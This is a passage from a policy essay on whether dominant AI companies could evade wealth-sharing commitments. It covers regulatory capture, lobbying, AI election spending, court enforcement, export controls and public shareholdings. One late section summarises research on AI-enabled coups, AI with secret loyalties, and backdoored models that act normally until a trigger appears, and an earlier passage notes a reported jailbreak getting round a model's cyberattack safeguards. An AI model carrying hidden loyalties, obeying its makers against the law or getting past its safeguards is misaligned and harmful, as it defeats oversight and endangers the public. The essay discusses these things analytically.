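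One example of weak evidence is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator. Olney expected the regulator to come to share the railways' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that it did, but the letter is evidence only of what Olney expected.

Carpenter and Moss also separated strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than without the regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit. They suspected most regulation is weakly captured and strong capture is much rarer. A government that collected only 80% of a windfall because the company had worn it down would be weakly captured, but the public would still be far richer than without the agreement.

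Neither the Apple case nor the minimum-tax exemption clearly passes their test. Companies gained from both, but that alone does not show that they caused the decisions, and Ireland and the United States could each cite a national interest.

A wealth-sharing agreement would make part of the test easier. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using laws that Congress has passed as a measure of the public interest. A contract that states what the company owes would serve the same purpose, because anyone could see whether a government had waived part of the debt. It would still be just as hard to prove that the company had brought about the waiver.

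### What companies gained by lobbying for a tax holiday

An American tax break from 2004 comes closer to meeting the test. At the time, American companies could put off paying US tax on foreign profits until they brought the money home. The American Jobs Creation Act gave them one chance to bring it home at a rate of no more than 5.25%, instead of 35%, and they brought home $312 billion.

*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compares companies' tax savings, calculated from their audited accounts, with their spending on lobbying. The 93 companies that lobbied spent about $283 million and saved $62.5 billion, or more than $220 for every dollar spent. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.5 million and saved over $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

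This calculation credits lobbying with the entire tax break, which assumes Congress would not have passed it otherwise. If lobbying raised the chance of passage from 40% to 50%, its expected benefit was a tenth of the tax savings, or about $22 per dollar spent. The study also covers only one campaign, which succeeded. Companies that lobby for a tax break and don't get it earn nothing. Mazza acknowledged that nobody knew whether the return was typical, because the benefits of lobbying are usually impossible to measure.

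Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to correct for another problem. Companies with the most money abroad had the most to gain, so they would tend to lobby more and save more even if lobbying achieved nothing. They therefore looked at the politics of the member of Congress who had historically received the most money from each company. Conservatives already favour lower taxes, so a company with a conservative ally should need to lobby less. The ally's views should not otherwise affect how much money the company brought home.

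On this estimate, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings for the median company. Chen and colleagues considered this an upper limit, partly because they left out lobbying from earlier years. Estimating the savings company by company is also odd, because the law offered the same low rate to companies that had not lobbied.

The lobbyists' timing was lucky because the World Trade Organization had ruled against an American export subsidy, and ending it would save the government about $50 billion. Companies competed for the savings. More than fifty multinationals formed a coalition to ask for the tax holiday, while exporters with little money abroad asked for a different tax break and got that too.

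Supporters of the policy had promised investment and jobs. Later studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed found that companies mostly used the money they brought home in other ways. One found that for every dollar they brought home, they paid an extra 60 to 92 cents to shareholders. The policy therefore served the companies, which had sought it, better than it served its stated purpose. It is uncertain how much they caused its adoption.

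If each dollar spent on lobbying saved a company $32, it could escape the $488 billion debt in the Windfall Clause's 2060 example by spending about $15 billion. There is little reason to expect that ratio to hold at such a scale, where opponents would also have far more reason to spend. But the company would still gain if each dollar saved it only $2.

### AI companies in politics

Some features of AI could make it easier for companies to capture their regulators. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the industry benefits from technology that changes quickly, regulators who know less than the companies they oversee, and money concentrated in a few firms. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to the companies for it, and the companies have interests of their own.

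In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues gave an early account of how AI companies might influence policy, based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which questions officials consider, and advocacy such as lobbying. Interviews can identify these channels of influence but cannot measure how much policy changed as a result.

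*The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) includes charitable giving, which can look harmless, among the ways that large companies gain political influence. Payments under a wealth-sharing agreement could also give a company influence if it chose who received them, which is a good reason to leave that choice to an independent distributor.

People also move between AI companies and government. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI before he became the White House's science and technology director in 2025, and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Such moves can bring governments expertise they lack. Carpenter and Moss discussed a more suspicious case, in which a member of an American telecoms regulator cast a pivotal vote in decisions that favoured the industry and joined a company the agency regulated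 just over a year later. Even there, they thought capture by the industry was plausible but unproven.

#### Money in the 2026 elections

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before. The AI industry has since spent far more than that on American elections, mostly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

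The largest AI political group, Leading the Future, wants national AI rules that would override state laws. It received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state contests (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

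By 20 October, groups that wanted stricter rules had spent about $39 million on candidates for Congress, compared with $34 million by Leading the Future's network, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

The money did not reliably win elections. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety law. A group backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost 39% to 35%. In November, most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Several Republicans backed by an affiliate of Public First also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

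Money may matter more in small races. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a group in Leading the Future's network spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. Spending can also influence lawmakers through fear. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, argued that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. If a lawmaker drops a bill to avoid an $8 million campaign, that influence won't appear in studies of votes.

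#### Signs that governments can still resist

Lawmakers have passed AI rules that much of the industry opposed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California and New York then adopted safety laws for the most advanced models. New York's governor signed Bores's bill only after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. The industry influenced that law but did not get what it wanted most, which was no state law.

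*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that technology companies would capture an AI regulator. They have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and many other powerful groups, including doctors, lawyers and media companies, would try to influence the regulator too. The first reason is less relevant here, because a company trying to escape a debt wants leniency, whatever happens to its competitors. The second is more relevant, because groups that expected a share of the windfall would have a strong reason to lobby for its collection.

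AI companies also oppose each other, as the elections showed. But Anthropic and OpenAI's backers disagree about safety rules, and they might agree about money if both companies had signed an agreement that was becoming expensive. And if one developer became dominant, the rest of the industry might not have enough money to fund the other side.

Voters also make capture harder. In a CNBC poll, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules for it, and in exit polling 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. Stigler's theory works best when the public isn't paying attention, as with oil quotas. Voters would probably notice if a company refused outright to hand over $488 billion, but they would be less likely to follow an argument about which subsidiaries count towards its profits, like the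 one Persia had with its oil company for decades.

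## Whether governments can still compel AI companies

A company that owed $488 billion and had lost its last appeal could still refuse to pay. A judge would need marshals, banks and sometimes foreign courts to collect the money. The outcome would depend on how many of them cooperated and on what else the government could do to the company.

### From judgment to payment

In the United States, the counterparty would first find out what the company owns, which it can do by questioning executives under oath. It would then ask a court for a writ, an order to seize particular property. If the property is money in a bank, the bank receives the writ, freezes the account and later pays the counterparty. Banks usually comply, because a bank that releases the money to anyone else can end up owing that amount itself.

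The counterparty may already have some security, because a company that wants to delay payment while it appeals normally has to post a bond. But no insurer could guarantee $488 billion, and a judge might accept a far smaller bond, as one did for Philip Morris in Illinois.

Few companies keep that much in the bank, so the counterparty would also have to seize shares, buildings and patents and find buyers for them. That can take many years. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, won about $1.2 billion from Venezuela in arbitration in 2016. To collect, it sought the sale of a company owned by Venezuela's state oil company, the American parent of the oil refiner Citgo. A judge in Delaware approved a sale only in November 2025, and the buyer still needed a licence from the US Treasury because of sanctions on Venezuela.

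In federal cases, US marshals usually carry out seizures. They are part of the Justice Department, which answers to the president, so they might be slow to act against a company the president favors.

Judges can also punish people for contempt, which means disobeying a court order. American judges rarely do this over an ordinary debt, because the usual remedy is to seize property. But executives who refuse an order for specific performance, such as the transfer of particular shares, can go to jail, which is another advantage of promising shares instead of cash. Fines are less useful, since a company that ignores a debt of $488 billion can ignore a fine too. Jailing executives again requires marshals, and the president can pardon criminal contempt, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1925.

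A court could also appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of a company's property or its whole business. A receiver could keep the AI running and send the income to the counterparty, which might raise far more than selling the computers. But the receiver would need engineers to stay, hand over passwords and keep the models working. They might refuse, and OpenAI's directors lost a similar dispute with their own staff in 2023.

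If the company keeps its assets abroad, the counterparty has to persuade foreign judges to recognise the judgment. In 2011 a court in Ecuador ordered the American oil company Chevron to pay for pollution in the Amazon, and Ecuador's highest court later set the sum at $9.5 billion. Chevron had almost nothing in Ecuador to seize, so the claimants tried Argentina, Brazil and Canada, without success. In 2014 an American judge barred them from collecting in the United States because he found that their side had won by fraud. Without the fraud they would have had a better chance, but they would still have needed a court to enforce the judgment in a country where Chevron had assets.

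Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions. A wealth-sharing agreement with an arbitration clause would let the counterparty pursue the company's assets in most of the world, although local courts and officials would still have to act.

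### The order that switched off two AI models

A government can also act without first winning a lawsuit. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the company's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This applied even to people inside the United States and to Anthropic's own employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

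Officials were worried about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reportedly found in Fable, a way around the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The company obeyed the order even though it thought it was a misunderstanding.

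The company had respectable legal arguments for resisting. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the Commerce Department cited. One lets it place temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers doubt it already has that power.

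The department often sends private letters of this kind, usually to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it restored access to Mythos for a list of "trusted partners", made up of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. It also agreed to offer Mythos only to approved American organisations.

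This is good evidence that the US government can still compel a leading AI company. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, gave up its best products within hours of receiving a letter. But it had a lot to lose from a longer fight. It relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and investors would be wary of a company whose products the government might switch off. A developer that already had its windfall would worry less about investors, and a yearly bill for hundreds of billions of dollars would give it more reason to resist than a 19-day interruption gave Anthropic.

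The government also had a lot of freedom in using this power. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that such letters do not need approval from the departments that review ordinary licences. He added that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's process for releasing new models.

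That process is supposed to be voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that it is voluntary "in name only". According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had still not published the details by mid-October. If officials used a process like this to collect a windfall from a company, the public might never learn what they demanded or what they let the company keep.

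### Payment in return for a licence

Export controls can also raise money. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let two American chip designers, NVIDIA and AMD, sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. McKay reported in *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* that the deal could bring in more than $1 billion a quarter if sales recovered.

The deal's legal basis was weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior Democrat in Congress, called the deal "a dangerous misuse of export controls" (Fortune, 2025). Later that month NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but published no regulation requiring it. NVIDIA warned investors that a request for the money might lead to litigation (Fortune, 2025).

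In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of a more powerful NVIDIA chip, the H200, and raised the government's share to 25%, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. The next month the administration turned that share into a tariff, as Jacobs explained in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*. The administration relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports for national security reasons.

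The import tariff applies to H200 chips sold to China because a Taiwanese company makes them and NVIDIA's licences require them to enter the United States for inspection before they go to the customer. This probably makes the charge easier to defend in court, although a challenger could still argue that it is a disguised export tax.

The sums have been small so far. It is unclear how much the government collected under the 15% arrangement, but the companies' sales put a rough limit on it.

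| Chip and period | Sales to China | Government's share | Most it could have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20, August to October 2025 | About $50 million | 15% | $7.5 million |
| AMD MI308, October to December 2025 | About $390 million | 15% | $59 million |
| NVIDIA H200, May to July 2026 | Less than $890 million | 25% | $223 million |

AMD reported the MI308 figure in its annual results, and its chief executive had said it was prepared to pay the 15%, according to Particle.news' *AMD Wins Licenses to Ship MI308 AI Chips to China*. The H20 figure comes from NVIDIA's earnings call. The H200 limit is 1% of NVIDIA's data centre revenue for the quarter, because the company said its shipments were below that level. Even $223 million would be less than 0.4% of its net income for that quarter.

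The main obstacle was China, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. NVIDIA told investors that Chinese restrictions had stopped it from selling all the chips it had licences for. In August 2026 China allowed some deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under the American licences but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

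Tying payment to a licence has a big advantage over suing for a debt, because the company cannot make the sale until it pays. NVIDIA's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that sells for $100 costs it roughly $25. If NVIDIA pays the government a $25 tariff and passes none of it on to its Chinese customers, it still keeps about $50 before overheads, which is much better than no sale. A company with such a margin should accept almost any charge smaller than that margin, as long as the government can actually block the sale.

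A government could apply the same idea to a windfall by making a developer's licence to sell AI depend on its payments. The order to Anthropic suggests how this might work for foreign customers, if courts accept that remote use of a model is an export. But the money would go to the US Treasury unless Congress decided otherwise, whereas the Windfall Clause is meant to help the whole world. A new president could also change the rate, which rose from 15% to 25% in about four months and could fall as quickly for a company the government favoured.

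### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have independent directors oversee it all.

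The Accord concerns safety, includes no promise to share profits, and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and thought AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

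The White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their independent board committees "will aim" to meet by that January date to review compliance, according to CNA. None of these deadlines has passed, so the Accord has no compliance record to judge.

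The deadlines will make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but a company that misses one breaks no law. It would risk bad publicity and the president's anger. After the June order, that anger might be enough to make most companies comply, at least while this president cares about the Accord. But a promise to pay for decades would need something that outlasts one administration.

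### How a company could outgrow the state

Some researchers think AI could eventually make threats like these useless. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examined how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. People who take power by force have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, a few people who controlled it would need much less cooperation.

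Davidson and colleagues worried most about AI that obeys one leader instead of the law, AI with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. They thought that leaders of AI companies, heads of state, or military officers might attempt a coup.

Avoiding a judgment is far easier than seizing and governing a country. The company would only need the officials who enforce judgments to decide that the fight was not worth it.

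*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described a slower process that could happen without anyone plotting it. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI takes over these roles, governments will have less reason to listen to their citizens. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partially similar case, since their rulers often depend little on taxpayers.

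This second argument is about ordinary people losing influence over governments as well as companies. Under it, a government could stay strong enough to collect a windfall but have little reason to share it with the public.

For either argument to defeat a wealth-sharing agreement, several things would have to be true, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

#### The company needs few people

Strikes and resignations would do little harm to a company with few human workers. OpenAI still depended on its staff in 2023, when they could overrule its board. NVIDIA's results are weak evidence that companies are becoming less dependent on staff. In the quarter to July 2026, its revenue was 106% higher than a year before, while its operating expenses, which include research and staff, rose by 55%. But other companies manufacture its chips and employ the people who do so. Neither example shows how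 well a company's AI could keep it running if most of its staff left.

#### The government needs the company

In defence, the evidence so far points the other way. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The Pentagon is unlikely to have discouraged its contractors from using Anthropic if the military could not manage without it. But AT&T's military work did help it in the 1950s, when the Defense Department argued against breaking it up. Governments may treat a supplier leniently long before they become unable to replace it.

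The June order is a small sign of dependence in administration and infrastructure. Some of the first organisations to get Mythos back operate and defend critical infrastructure. Officials may have chosen them because they were low-risk, but a long shutdown would also have harmed them most.

Governments still depend little on AI companies for revenue. NVIDIA's income tax expense in the quarter to July was about $12 billion, or $47 billion a year at that pace. Even if all of it went to the US federal government, it would be less than 1% of the roughly $5.2 trillion that the government collected in its 2025 financial year. But at the current US rate of 21%, a company with a windfall profit of $5 trillion would owe about $1 trillion in tax, and a government that had come to rely on that money might hesitate to jail the company's executives.

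#### The company can withhold its AI

This premise has the clearest evidence. In a single evening, Anthropic shut down a model worldwide that it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It did so to obey the government, but a company could also threaten a government with such a shutdown.

The threat works only if users have no alternatives. In June they had several, including Anthropic's own older models, which the order did not cover. Anthropic itself argued that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws as Fable. The gap between the best model and the next best would have to be much larger, and last longer, before a government had to give in.

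#### The AI obeys its makers, not the law

The coup scenario also requires AI that will help its makers break the law. Researchers have trained models to behave normally until a secret trigger appears, so hidden loyalties are technically plausible. There is no public evidence that any company has built them into a product for its executives' benefit. The company would also need to control its AI reliably, a problem no developer has solved.

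### What the company still needs

AI companies depend heavily on the countries where they operate. In August 2026 NVIDIA agreed to guarantee some of the costs of a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI will lease computing space for 20 years. The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and NVIDIA's guarantee could reach $105 billion. Ohio failed to control Standard Oil partly because the company could move its legal home to New Jersey. Moving a 4-gigawatt campus would be much harder, and a government could shut it down by cutting off the power.

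NVIDIA told investors that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could slow its customers' growth, and that adding more takes several years and involves significant regulatory challenges. When a company needs a permit, the government can ask for something in return. The chips come largely from Taiwan, so even a company that controlled its own power plants would need suppliers outside the country where its data centres are.

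The company also needs courts. Its wealth consists mostly of shares, contracts, patents and bank deposits, which are worth little unless judges and banks respect them. If it defied a final judgment, a court could freeze its accounts, and customers might question whether to keep paying. Its shareholders would have a strong reason to remove the managers, but could not do so if the managers held enough votes to stop them.

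Competitors further limit a dominant company's power. They would gladly take its customers if a court shut it down, and they can help the government investigate it. In Anthropic's case, the warning about Fable came from Amazon, which builds its own AI models. However, competitors would be less helpful if they had signed the same agreement and also hoped to escape it.

These are strong reasons to doubt that any AI company could openly defy the United States today, but weaker reasons to doubt that one could in twenty years. A dominant developer could use its windfall to buy power stations, data centres and rivals, and it might need less outside capital. But these purchases take time and are easy to see. A regulator with authority to block them could keep the company dependent on others, if it acted before the company became too useful to oppose.

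A company could avoid some of its obligations to share wealth while still depending on the government. If the government relied on the company's AI for air defence and the company relied on the government for electricity, either could do great harm by cutting the other off. They would probably negotiate, and the public could lose much of its share of the wealth in the settlement without anyone defying a court.

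### Small countries, large markets and the home government

A government's leverage over a company also depends on the country, and small countries have the least. Ecuador could not collect from Chevron, and an AI company that sells its services over the internet might have even less property there. Such a country would do best with an arbitration award that it could ask courts in richer countries to enforce.

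A large foreign market has more power, because it can shut the company out. China showed this when it restricted purchases of the H200, a restriction no American licence could overcome. But the threat is limited to what the company earns in that market. Suppose a country provides 5% of the profits in the Windfall Clause's 2060 example, or $250 billion a year. Threatening to cut that off could easily make the company pay the country a 5% share of the debt, about $24 billion, but not the full $488 billion owed to everyone. Countries that together provided a quarter of the profits could threaten to cut off $1.25 trillion a year, but they would have to stay united while the company offered each of them a separate deal.

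The company's home government might also side with it, as the United States sided with its multinationals over the global minimum tax. If a European court then ordered an American developer to pay, seizing the money could cause a trade dispute with Washington.

The home government is the hardest to defy. It can arrest executives, freeze accounts, stop exports and cut off power, and most of the company's staff probably live in its territory. But a dominant developer would also have the most reason to influence this government, which is the one most likely to rely on the company for defence and tax revenue. In June 2026 one cabinet secretary took Anthropic's best models off the market with a letter, and brought them back with later letters. If collecting a windfall depended on a decision like that, the company could avoid paying by changing one official's mind.

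## Whether public shareholdings would hold better than promises of payment

If the public already owned part of a dominant developer, no official would have to collect a windfall from it. A fund with 5% of the shares would own 5% of the company however rich the company became. OpenAI, Anthropic, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all took up versions of this idea in 2026.

A promise to pay later leaves the money with the company until the public can collect it. Once a company has transferred shares, it has done what it promised, and to renege it would have to find a way to take the value back. Shares also need no windfall trigger, so nobody has to prove that profits have passed 1% of gross world product, and the company does not have to agree to anything when the money arrives.

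A shareholding gives the public a claim on ordinary profits too. At the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates and 2026 world output, a company with $1 trillion in annual profit would owe about $8.7 billion. A 5% stake's share of the same profit, ignoring tax, would be $50 billion. The Clause would yield more than a 5% stake only if annual profit passed about $1.6 trillion, but at much higher profits it would yield far more, because its top rate is 50%.

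The drawback for the company is that shares cost their full price on the day it gives them away. Five per cent of OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion is $42.6 billion, about 66 times the $649 million that O'Keefe and colleagues estimated their Clause would cost a company with a 1% chance of a windfall. If the chance were 50%, the same method would put the cost of the Clause at about $32 billion, not far from the price of the shares. A developer that expects a windfall and intends to pay should therefore find the two commitments similarly expensive. One that would readily sign the Clause but refuse to give up the shares may doubt that it will ever have to pay.

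### How a shareholding can lose its value

The simplest way for a company to keep money from its shareholders is to pay no dividends. Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, does not expect to pay one "in the foreseeable future", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. That is normal for a growing company, and a fund that needs cash can sell some shares. But a fund that is not allowed to sell has to wait for the directors to declare a dividend. Persia was in a similar position after 1933, when part of its royalty depended on dividends that the oil company's directors set.

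A large shareholding also may not give its owner any say in the company. Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026). The founders' special share carries 50.1% of those votes but no claim on profits. Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts that give them rights their shares do not. A public fund could likewise pair its shares with a contract that let it inspect the accounts and veto certain deals.

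Dilution happens when a company issues new shares, so that each existing share represents a smaller fraction of the company. Suppose a company is worth $852 billion and has 1 billion shares, of which a public fund holds 50 million. The company then issues another billion shares. If it sells them at the full price of $852 each, the fund's percentage halves but the company's value doubles, so the fund loses nothing. If it sells them to its founders at a tenth of that price, the fund loses $19.2 billion.

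A company can also transfer the assets that make it valuable. Suppose its AI business is worth $800 billion, and the founders have the company sell that business for $100 billion to a new company they own. The fund still owns 5% of the original company, but that company is now worth $700 billion less.

| What the company does | Company's value afterwards | Fund's share | Value of the fund's stake |
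|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $852 billion | 5% | $42.6 billion |
| Doubles its shares, selling the new ones at full price | $1,704 billion | 2.5% | $42.6 billion |
| Doubles its shares, selling the new ones at a tenth of the price | $937 billion | 2.5% | $23.4 billion |
| Sells its AI business to the founders for $100 billion | $152 billion | 5% | $7.6 billion |

Even a sale at the full $800 billion would hurt the public if the AI business later grew tenfold, because 5% of it would then be worth $400 billion.

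A fund could protect itself against dilution with a right to buy new shares before anyone else. But keeping its 5% in the fair sale would cost another $42.6 billion, which it might not have. It could instead have a right to free shares whenever the company issued more. Those free shares would dilute other investors, and AI developers, which raise money often, would resist that. Anthropic raised about $117 billion in its November share sale. A ban on cheap sales to insiders, with an exception for ordinary staff pay, would prevent the worst abuse and place little burden on an honest company.

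The law protects a shareholder against asset transfers better than it protects the counterparty in John Bridge's example. A minority shareholder can sue directors who sell a business to insiders for too little, and pension funds and other outside owners would lose money on the same sale. But a judge would still have to value the business, and legislatures can weaken the protection. In 2025, after several large companies left or threatened to leave, Delaware made it easier for controlling shareholders to shield their deals from such lawsuits.

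When the US government took its stake in Intel in August 2025, it guarded against the company transferring assets. It received the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its chipmaking foundry business falls below 51%. An AI developer could accept a similar term covering the business that builds its most advanced models.

### Proposals from the companies

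In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund could own shares in AI companies and in the businesses that use their products, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that it left open where the fund's first money would come from.

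Sam Altman has suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of market value on companies above a certain size, payable in shares to a public fund. If a company paid with new shares and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22% of the company after ten years and just over half after 28 years. A legislature could repeal the tax, but the fund would keep the shares it had already received.

By July, OpenAI had discussed a more specific plan with the Trump administration, under which each leading American developer would put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's. The Irish Times reported that the talks were at an early, "conceptual" stage, that a deal might need an act of Congress, and that it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree. Asked since then about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump told TIME magazine "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says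 US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Anthropic announced its own plan in October, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Tenfold growth would allow five additions if each rise is measured from the last one, or 18 if they are all measured from the baseline. The fund could then own 15% or 41% of the company, but only if the board chose to add the shares.

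Anthropic will wholly own the fund, so the shares will be easier to take back than a gift to an outside charity. A limited liability company, the fund's legal form, also gives Anthropic more control and requires less disclosure than a charitable foundation would, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told the outlet that the announcement was more an intention than "an act now". Anthropic has promised to publish more about how the fund will work.

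Elon Musk recommended giving shares directly to the public instead, and pledged one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, to "every kid in America" in 2027. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) valued the pledge at about $10.7 billion. No fund manager or legislature could withhold shares that people owned themselves, but many people might sell long before a windfall. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who became very rich.

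### Half of every large AI company

Sanders wants the public to own much more. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50% of a company's stock, paid in stock, on any company with annual sales of $200 million or more from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies already at or above the threshold would owe the tax 90 days after the bill became law, and others soon after they reached it.

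A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

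A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the AI company could not own the other businesses, lend to them or share directors with them. A company that moved its legal home abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same.

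Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is more than $1,000 for every American. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because the fund would own half of the companies, they would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. NVIDIA earned about $261 billion a year at its latest quarterly pace, so even its entire profit would cover little more than a third of those dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

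Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. AP reported that he and Altman had met but remained far apart on the size of the public's stake. Sanders thought those who favoured a 5% stake hoped to "buy off the public".

### Could a company still escape?

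Companies would probably start avoiding Sanders's bill through the way they separated AI from their other businesses. The owners of a mixed company would keep all of the ordinary business but only half of the AI business, so they would save $50 billion for every $100 billion of assets they could classify as ordinary rather than AI. Google's search engine, for instance, uses AI throughout, but Google's lawyers would have a strong incentive to argue that it is an ordinary business.

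The published summary of the bill has no rule about shares that a company issues after paying the tax. If the company then issued 25% more shares to other investors, the public's stake would fall from 50% to 40%. The commission could vote against this, but half the votes is not a majority, and some companies have special shares with extra voting power. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary voting shares would bring only about 25% of the general vote. The bill would take stock in proportion to all outstanding stock, but the founders' special class has only one share, which would be difficult to divide.

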